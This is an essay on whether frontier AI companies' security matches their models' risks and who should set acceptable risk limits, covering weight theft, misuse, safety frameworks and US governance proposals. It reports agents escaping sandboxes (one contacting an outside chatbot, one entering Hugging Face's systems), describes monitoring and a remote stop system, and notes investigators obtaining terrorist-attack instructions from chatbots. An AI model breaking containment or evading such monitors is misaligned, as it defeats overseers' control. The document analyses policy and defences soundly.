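# Whether AI companies' security matches the risk of their models, and who should set the acceptable level of risk

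## What AI companies must protect, and what it means to accept a risk

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models and largely decide for themselves how to guard and test them and when to release them. Is their security good enough, given what the models could do if somebody stole them, a customer misused them, or they acted outside the limits their developers set? Should the companies, governments, or government-licensed auditors decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable?

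Such a company is usually called a frontier developer, meaning one that trains models at or near the highest current capability. The two questions depend on each other, because how well a developer ought to guard a model depends on how large a risk of theft is tolerable, and whether the model's overall risk is tolerable depends partly on how well the developer guards it.

### What there is to protect

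An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's rules or monitoring. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained that stealing weights is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Reported training costs were 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

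Besides the weights, AI companies must protect research insights, such as the model's architecture (its structure before training begins) and the improvements that made training work. These are harder to keep secret than the weights, which fill terabytes, so an unusual transfer stands out. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many more employees need to know it. Anyone who obtains these insights still needs data and computing power to build a model, which suggests that the insights are worth most to a rival company or a state that has both.

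Besides protecting secrets, AI companies must contain their models, which means keeping each model within the computers, networks and tasks its developer has allowed. This matters because developers let their models run programs, use websites and work through long tasks on real computers.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that guarding particular copies then has no value, so the only decision about risk for those models is whether to publish the weights.

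### Theft, misuse and failed containment

A thief may be an outsider who uses unpatched software or a stolen password, or may already work for the company. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at the weights, including bribery, extortion and planting a candidate among the job applicants. Because nobody can recall a copied file, defences against all of these methods aim to stop anyone from copying the weights. They reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, and they give staff interfaces for using a model without being able to copy them.

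A customer can misuse a model without breaking in, simply by opening an account and asking for help with something harmful. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from early 2025, reported by the developer Anthropic, in which a criminal with limited technical skills gave an AI coding agent a false cover story and used it to run a data-extortion campaign. The campaign hit 17 organisations in one month, with ransom demands of up to 500,000 dollars. Better protection of the model's weights would not have stopped this, so RAND treats misuse of the legitimate service as a separate problem and leaves it out of its scale. Companies can defend against misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts, and restricting access to the most dangerous abilities. These defences are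 hard to design because a public service has to admit almost everyone and still pick out the few who misuse it, and because the same ability can serve good and bad ends. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins.

Containment can fail without any criminal involved. A customer or the developer may give the model an innocent task, and the model may use a network, account or machine that nobody had permitted it to use. Filters that look for malicious customers will tend to miss this because the request was harmless. A tightly closed network, narrow permissions, close monitoring of what the model does and a reliable way to stop it all help. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues still listed the escape of AI systems from human control as a more speculative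 concern than misuse, but by the end of 2025 several developers had written it into their policies. METR, a research group that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its comparison shows that Google DeepMind has a category for misalignment (a model pursuing aims that conflict with its developer's), while Naver and xAI have one for loss of control.

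The three failures can overlap. Some of the policies that METR compared include tests for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other servers and keep running there. A model that did this would break containment and steal its own weights at the same time, using an insider's access.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND developed a scale for security against the theft of model weights. It interviewed about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

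| Level | Attack that the protection should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups for which the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and by insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
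| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The world's most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

RAND's scale includes insiders only from SL3 up. A company at SL2 may have done everything its level requires and still have no protection designed against its own staff, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that stage. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. The same state could be the attacker at both levels, but SL4 covers the kind of operation it can mount more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the few on which it spares no effort. RAND is also more cautious about what SL5 systems can do. It says that systems at the first four levels "can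 likely thwart" their attackers, but that one could at most plausibly claim this for SL5, and it judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach that level.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another; excellent software security, for example, does little against a bribed employee. RAND states that the levels connect measures with likely results and do not imply what result is required. Somebody therefore has to decide which level a given model needs, and that means deciding how much risk to accept.

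### How a decision about risk is built

Engineers in older industries have settled terms for such decisions. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for writers of safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm.

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The hazard is that criminals could use that skill. To estimate the likelihood of harm, the company needs to know how many criminals want such a tool, how easily they could get it, and how quickly the owners of vulnerable software fix it. The severity could range from a website going down for an afternoon to a hospital being unable to open its patient records. The guide requires the company to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so it must include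 criminal use in its estimate even if it built the model for defenders. The company then adds safeguards, such as refusing certain requests and checking who its customers are, and estimates the risk again. The risk that remains after all safeguards is called the residual risk. If it is too high, the company adds more safeguards and repeats the estimate. Otherwise, it may release the model.

In principle, every step of this procedure before the judgment that a risk is "too high" is a matter of evidence, but that judgment depends on values. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk, which they treat as another name for acceptable risk, as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Two experts could agree that a model creates a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a disaster and still disagree about releasing it, and further tests of the model would not settle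 their disagreement. One may think that the expected medical research outweighs the danger, while the other may object that the people in danger never consented to it.

Koessler and colleagues break this value judgement into three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and which way to err when the estimates are uncertain. These trade-offs raise older questions, such as what a human life is worth and how much future generations matter. Measuring the risk can show which of these disagreements matter in practice. If the estimated risk is tiny or enormous, people with very different values may reach the same answer. For risks in between, the answer depends on who decides. Koessler and colleagues note that AI companies already decide implicitly each time they develop or release a model.

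Safety engineers call the person in that position the "risk owner." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), describes how the risk owner must either accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. For frontier AI, the risk owner is in practice the developer. Other industries divide the job. In US aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

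### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A decision-maker can set a limit in advance in more than one way. A risk threshold states the limit as the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a town council worried about a dangerous road might decide to tolerate no more than one death there in ten years. A capability threshold is a limit on what a machine can do, used as a stand-in for the risk. Since the council can't determine a car's chance of causing a death by inspecting it, it might instead require any car that can exceed 200 kilometres an hour to have better brakes before it uses the road. A car dealer might object that his new model adds almost no risk because plenty of fast cars already use the road. He is appealing to marginal risk, which is the risk something adds compared with a chosen baseline.

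AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, for the council's reason: they can test what a model does far more reliably than they can estimate how many people it will harm. But a capability threshold leaves out much of what determines the harm, including how many malicious people there are and how well society has prepared for them. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

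The dealer's argument has a weakness too, because he can repeat it every year. If each new car only has to be about as safe as the cars already on the road, deaths can climb steadily even though no single model adds many. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same possibility for AI as a "boiling frog" dynamic, and find that developers choose quite different baselines. In the policies that METR compared in December 2025, for example, OpenAI measured a model's help to would-be makers of biological weapons against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Amazon measured a model's help against other publicly available research or tools, so its baseline rises with what competitors release.

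Percentages can also mislead. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks, so a statement of marginal risk should give the absolute number.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A developer sets out its limits in a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. A typical framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, specifies when it tests, and commits the company to strengthening protection of the weights and safeguards on the service once a model approaches a threshold. Nine of the twelve gave conditions for halting a release, and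 eight for halting development. All twelve included provisions for revising the framework, so companies can change the limits they set.

Most of these frameworks followed from the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies agreed to at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR counts four more companies that have joined since. Each company promised to publish a framework stating the point at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". In the most extreme case, according to the UK government, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds.

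Governments were present at Seoul, but the commitments let companies set their own risk thresholds. The companies were to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and they could state their thresholds as capabilities, as estimates of risk or in other terms. The governments also declared that they meant to identify thresholds for severe risk themselves. As of January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found no single authoritative and universally accepted set. Legislation has begun to make the companies' commitments legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53, in the text that METR quoted in December 2025, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets the developer set the thresholds.

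### Who should decide

There are four positions on whether this arrangement should continue. The first is that companies should keep setting the limits, because they know their models best and can adapt the rules as quickly as the technology changes. The second is that government should set the limit, because the risk falls on the public. Koessler and colleagues take this position, calling regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. The third is that companies should write their own safety plans, and independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by government, should judge whether those plans are adequate. The fourth is that the current risks of frontier development are all unacceptable, whoever sets or checks the limit, so the work should stop until that changes.

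## The case for letting the companies decide

People who would let the companies set the limits usually begin by arguing that the companies know the most about their models. A developer has the training data, its test results and records of what its staff saw a model do before anyone outside could try it. An official would have to ask the developer for nearly all of this, and the company might have moved on to its next model by the time it answered.

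Companies can also act faster than Congress. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) in training at OpenAI found a gap in its closed network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. In those eleven days it investigated the cause and added two independent blocks, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In December the Associated Press reported, in an article that WPXI carried, that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a federal AI law.

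Routine improvements can be large too. Some outsiders try to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its output, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attempts to extract its Astra model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against the original GPT-6 version and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2. OpenAI ran that test itself, so the figures deserve some caution. Still, if a regulator had written the older safeguards into a rule, the company could not have replaced them until the rule was amended.

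### How OpenAI takes a model from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, shows how such a decision works. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment (use by its own staff) and external deployment (release to customers). Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

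OpenAI combines four protections. Alignment means getting the model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks that the model can reach. Blocking safeguards, mostly programs called classifiers, detect and stop dangerous requests and actions. Monitoring detects odd behaviour so that staff can investigate and intervene. OpenAI assumes that any of these can fail, and it changes how much it relies on each as the model moves from one stage to the next.

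During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. The model works inside a sandbox with narrow permissions. The sandbox runs on a virtual machine, which separates it from the physical computer, and the whole cluster of computers has no internet connection. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. It rebuilt this part of its systems after a research model escaped its isolation during a test in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

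If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security staff and the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also stop any research job through a central system named Control Room. The software that runs a model checks with Control Room for permission to produce output, so cancelling the permission stops the output within 35 seconds. The delay comes from permissions temporarily stored by the software, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report on the system, adds that every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. These precautions matter partly because research jobs can be too large for a person to read every step. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics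 of fluids.

At the next stage, employees start using the model for ordinary work outside the sandbox. The model can now reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so if it misbehaves it could damage the systems on which OpenAI builds everything else. Isolation offers little protection here, so the company relies on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Before this stage, it tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of work by Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in realistic tasks. Finally, it measures how easy the model is to monitor, since a model that reveals an intention to cheat in its written reasoning is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

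Once the public can use a model, some users will want it to do harm. OpenAI therefore runs more tests, including automated attacks on its safeguards, and publishes the results in a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews the alarms from monitoring during internal use. After release, its investigators look for patterns of abuse across many accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time would miss. The company also reserves some of its models' strongest cyber and biology abilities for vetted experts.

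According to 日本時事新聞, a Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The *Preparedness Framework*, the safety framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, defines the group as an internal body of OpenAI leaders who recommend the safeguards a model needs. (OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).) The people who weigh any evidence from outside testers therefore belong to OpenAI or its foundation.

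The procedure does support the claim about knowledge. No outside agency has Codex records to replay or a monitor on every training run. In September the monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The stop switch works in 35 seconds, but that speed helps little while people are still deciding whether to use it, which is presumably why contact with the internet now triggers the stop automatically.

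Knowing a model best is a good reason to let a company estimate its risk, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how much risk other people should bear, because expertise in neural networks gives it no special authority over that value judgement. OpenAI's leaders seem to accept this, at least for the largest question. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on a proposal by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, the company believes society should decide how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence.

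The companies' knowledge may also be shrinking. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behavior is getting harder to understand. If she is right, developers will still know more than anyone else, but they may know too little to be sure a model is safe.

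A company that can tighten a safeguard within days can loosen a risk limit just as quickly, and some have already changed their pledges. A government limit also does not have to slow engineers down. A law on AI could set the tolerable level of risk, as the US aviation regulator does for accidents, and let each company choose and improve its safeguards.

### The race to the top

Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. After a disaster, a developer could lose its customers and its reputation, and its best researchers could leave for a rival. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a company can use these pressures to make its competitors safer too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this the "race to the top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good press then pushes the others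 to copy it.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate this effect because it happens through thousands of separate, uncoordinated decisions.

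The evidence for this is largely Amodei's own testimony, and it makes his company look good, but one recent episode allows a partial check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work within a company and have nearly as much access as an employee. Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The practice had spread from one company to its main rival in about nine weeks, though no law required it.

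OpenAI adopted a narrower programme than Altman had promised. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to the NPR report, which Head Topics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge.

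This is roughly what one would expect if the pressure comes from job applicants and journalists, who can easily see whether a company has outside evaluators but not which files those evaluators may open. It is also hard to know how much of the pressure, if any, came from competition. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the move to politics: California had just sued OpenAI, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, and OpenAI linked the programme to a commitment it had made at the White House.

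Amodei accepts that competition can also cause a race to the bottom. A company that spends months on safety may lose business to one that does not. A serious failure would hurt many people who are neither customers nor staff of the company responsible, so the company would not bear most of their losses. He also admits a tension in his own strategy, since the leading company has the most influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

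OpenAI says it faced the same problem when it paused its training, which hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Altman and Brockman therefore propose shared standards, under which every company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a set level of capability. InfoCom notes that they leave open who would enforce the standards and what part governments would play. Amodei goes further and says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

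### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a joint promise of this kind. Its full title, as Hindustan Times gives it in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Accord and the Joint Commitment are thus one document, a single page long. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. (Hindustan Times lists Brockman as OpenAI's signatory, while the Associated Press names Altman.)

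The text comes close to stating the first position outright. It begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the wording that The Western Journal quotes in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company agrees to do four things:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
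2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls, receive the reports and ensure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and the text states that it may make sense to make these steps law later. For now, nothing in it is legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, published by the news site Axios. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, although both companies have their own safety frameworks.

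The Accord can have effects even though it is unenforceable. Anyone can now compare a signatory's conduct with its promises, and OpenAI cited the Accord when it let its four assessors in. Supporters can also point out that the Accord goes beyond internal checks, since an outsider has to look at the controls and directors have to hear the results.

The weak point is that the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer could choose a lax limit, keep to it and pass the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so one company's clean report may mean something quite different from another's. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, distrusts the whole approach. After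 questioning Nvidia's chief executive in December, she said his conduct showed why Congress has to pass laws.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a statement by governments in November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. That counts equally against leaving everything to the companies and against handing everything to a ministry.

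### The argument from limited government

Someone who has little faith in AI companies may still prefer that they, rather than the government, decide how much risk is acceptable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argues that the companies took on more duties during 2026 while nobody defined the government's own powers. It is unclear which agency judges whether a company has kept its commitments, and there is no set threshold for failure. Yet the executive can impose heavy penalties, and Cato thinks it did so with little or no justification when it placed export controls on a leading AI company. Cato says that officials need not publish their reasons and that the company has nowhere to appeal.

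Cato is especially worried by a remark from Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". Cato sees a danger of "jawboning", in which officials obtain a supposedly voluntary agreement by hinting at what will happen to anyone who refuses. On that reading, the White House Accord is less voluntary than it looks. Companies cannot be sure what would count as breaking the accord or what would happen if they refused to sign it.

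Cato also holds that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers much of what people do with AI models, such as writing, arguing and looking things up. If a president can withdraw a model as dangerous without explaining why, he can also withdraw one because he dislikes its answers, and the public has to take his word about the danger. Cato expects this temptation to outlast the present administration, because a power that one president uses against "woke" models is available to the next for a different purpose.

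The censorship Cato warns about is still a prediction. The closest example in its article is the Federal Trade Commission's intention to act against companies if it considers ideological bias in their models a deceptive business practice. Many of the limits in dispute have little to do with speech. Requiring a developer to protect its weights from theft, or to keep an unfinished model off the internet, does not restrict what anyone may say or read. The danger of censorship is greater with rules about which answers a released model may give, and Cato has a point there that any legislator would need to address.

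Cato objects to power without rules, and a statute could supply the rules. It could name the responsible agency, publish the threshold and require officials to give reasons that a court could review. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a comment for Cato on a framework by Senator Cantwell, Londono (2026) wrote that a federal law could benefit consumers and industry, provided it was a single statute overriding the states' separate laws. He regards a patchwork of state rules as costly and confusing.

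The companies also have trouble meeting Cato's standards. OpenAI publishes a framework and test results, but it can rewrite the framework itself, and members of the public who think the limit allows too much risk have no way to appeal. Defenders of the companies can reply that no developer can ban a rival's product and that dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. OpenAI similarly argues that commercial competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power. Competition gives the companies a real advantage over a government with unchecked discretion, but it does less for people who never signed up for the service, because they cannot escape the risk by cancelling an account.

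### Companies that ask for binding rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked governments to restrict the freedom they now have. Amodei has outlined principles for binding legislation, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI also said that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation.

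A company that trusted its own judgement completely would still want its rivals to bear the same costs, so these requests are not necessarily an admission that the companies judge badly. A less flattering explanation is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves, for instance by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of this. Either motive could explain why a company wants a law without showing that the law would be bad.

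A company can also ask for binding rules without asking the government to choose the acceptable level of risk. A national version of California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, would preserve much of the case for letting the companies decide, since they would still use their own knowledge to set their limits and could no longer ignore those limits when a competitor pulled ahead. The public could hold a company to its limit but would have no say in setting it.

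## The case for government setting the limit

Those who want government to limit AI risk see the danger from a frontier model as an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the sale. A factory that pollutes a river does the same kind of harm to the people downstream. A patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the company that trained the model, and nobody asked whether she accepted the risk. The company keeps the income if all goes well, but it could not pay for the damage from a severe enough disaster. It also loses business if it holds back while its competitors carry on. On this view, the limit should bind every developer and come from a body that the public can vote out of office or challenge in court.

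### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a finished model. (All figures are illustrative.) The release would earn the company $5 billion, and society, including the company, would gain $8 billion. The release also has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to $10 trillion of harm. The company can lose at most $1 trillion, its entire worth, because it would then be bankrupt. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

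| | Gain | Possible loss | Expected loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $5 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | +$4 billion |
| Society | $8 billion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | −$2 billion |

By its own accounts, the company should release the model, but society would be better off if it did not. This could happen even if the company were honest and careful and estimated the risk perfectly, because $9 trillion of the possible harm does not appear in its accounts.

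The company breaks even on the release if the chance of disaster is 0.5 per cent, since 0.5 per cent of $1 trillion is $5 billion. Society breaks even at 0.08 per cent. If the chance is between those two figures, the company gains from a release that makes society poorer.

An AI company could realistically be worth a trillion dollars. Senator Chris Van Hollen spoke of Anthropic's "$1 trillion IPO" when the company sold shares to the public in November, according to CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*. Much of that value rests on investors' hopes for future profits and would vanish after a disaster, so victims could collect only a small part of the trillion dollars that shareholders lost.

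The answer depends heavily on the probability of disaster. At 0.01 per cent, society's expected gain would be $7 billion and the release would be a good bet for everyone, so the calculation is no reason to think that any particular model is too dangerous. It also counts a small chance of ruin as equal to a modest certain loss, which many people would not. They might refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion disaster even if the benefits came to $11 billion, so they would want a stricter limit than the break-even point.

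Competition widens the gap. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a company that waits gives up its $5 billion while most of the danger remains, and the rival can reason the same way. In an NHPR interview, *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, described "enormous competitive pressure" to release products quickly. She was discussing a test by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Four undercover investigators posed as attackers and obtained detailed instructions for a terrorist attack from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each within about 12 hours. The test is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but weaker evidence that haste was the cause, since a company that took its time might have failed too.

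### How far liability and insurance close the gap

If courts could make the company pay for all the harm, its expected result would change from a gain of $4 billion to a loss of $5 billion, and it would not release the model. That is the right decision in this example, but full liability would also stop some good releases. Because the company would pay for all the harm but earn only five-eighths of the benefit, it would refuse to release any model with a chance of disaster above 0.05 per cent, even though society gains from releases with a chance of up to 0.08 per cent. A government that sets the limit can, at least in principle, count the whole benefit to society.

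Real liability is much weaker than this. A court can't take more than the company owns, and victims usually have to win their case before they are paid. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei wants to keep the existing rule, under which companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care and courts divide responsibility according to fault. If a court had only an even chance of finding the company at fault, the company's expected loss would halve to $500 million. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a stricter approach in the SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could spare victims from having to prove carelessness, but it could not increase the money available to pay them.

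Compulsory insurance could add to it. A fair premium for the full $10 trillion would be $10 billion, twice what the company expects to earn, so the company would not release the model. With partial cover, each extra trillion dollars would cost the company $1 billion in premiums, so it would still go ahead unless the law required more than $4 trillion of cover. The insurer could go bankrupt too, so it might charge too little for a loss it would never pay in full. It would also have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, whereas for a $50 million data breach it could learn from past claims and charge careless companies more.

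Liability and insurance can thus deal with many ordinary accidents, but they are weakest for the largest disasters, which are the reason for wanting a limit. They also pay out after the harm, when some victims may be dead. In the passage thezvi quotes, Amodei rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety. He wants regulation as well, and does not think complying with it should protect a company from being sued.

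### Why the limit should come from government

A tax could also align the company's interest with society's. A $9 billion charge on the release, equal to the expected harm missing from the company's accounts, would make the company stop. But to set the charge, officials would have to estimate the chance of disaster and put a price on the lives at stake, the same judgements they would need to set a limit.

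Such judgements are partly about values, so supporters of this position care a great deal about who makes them. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the Senate with 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked that any federal law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to stay free to go further. One reason they gave was that neither the public nor lawmakers can see whether companies are keeping their own commitments. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that penalties for breaking a standard should not depend on "political whims", so the group wants fixed rules rather than more power for whoever is president.

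Elected officials have a claim to speak for the public that no company has. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November's elections, though some may have been thinking of their electricity bills. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) cites a finding that four in five Americans want government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But people can want rules and still distrust the officials who would write them. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents to CBS's own poll said government policy will probably not ensure appropriate use of AI.

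The appeal to consent also applies to people whom a national government doesn't represent, because an engineered disease would cross borders. Someone in Kenya has no more say over Congress than over Anthropic. An American limit would still help her, since anything that makes a model less useful for starting a pandemic protects everyone, but Congress would have no duty to consider the risk to her life when setting it.

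### Who would set, inspect and stop

Several people and groups turned this argument into concrete plans in 2026. The most detailed is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles in October, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The anonymous pamphlet *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) models its plan on the rules for nuclear material and pathogens. Amodei proposed five principles at the end of November, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them. Anthropic had already sent members of Congress a private draft bill, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

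Besides the SAFE AI Act, Hashim and colleagues describe two other bills in Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, which relies on licensed private auditors and sets no binding federal standards. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* covers the American AI Security Act, a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would assign reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA). In the table, NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

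| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from ARI and others | Government | Independent auditors | Not specified |
| Blueprint by ARI | A federal regulator | Federal examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited private firms | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
| Cantwell's principles | NIST, with other agencies | Government and independent experts | No release until the model passes an independent audit |
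| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST with energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies | Federal examiners inside the company | Not specified |
| Amodei's principles | Legislation, through mandatory safety thresholds | Government or licensed private testers, plus embedded evaluators | Government, through an administrative process |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers write safety plans; the bill fixes when government may step in | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
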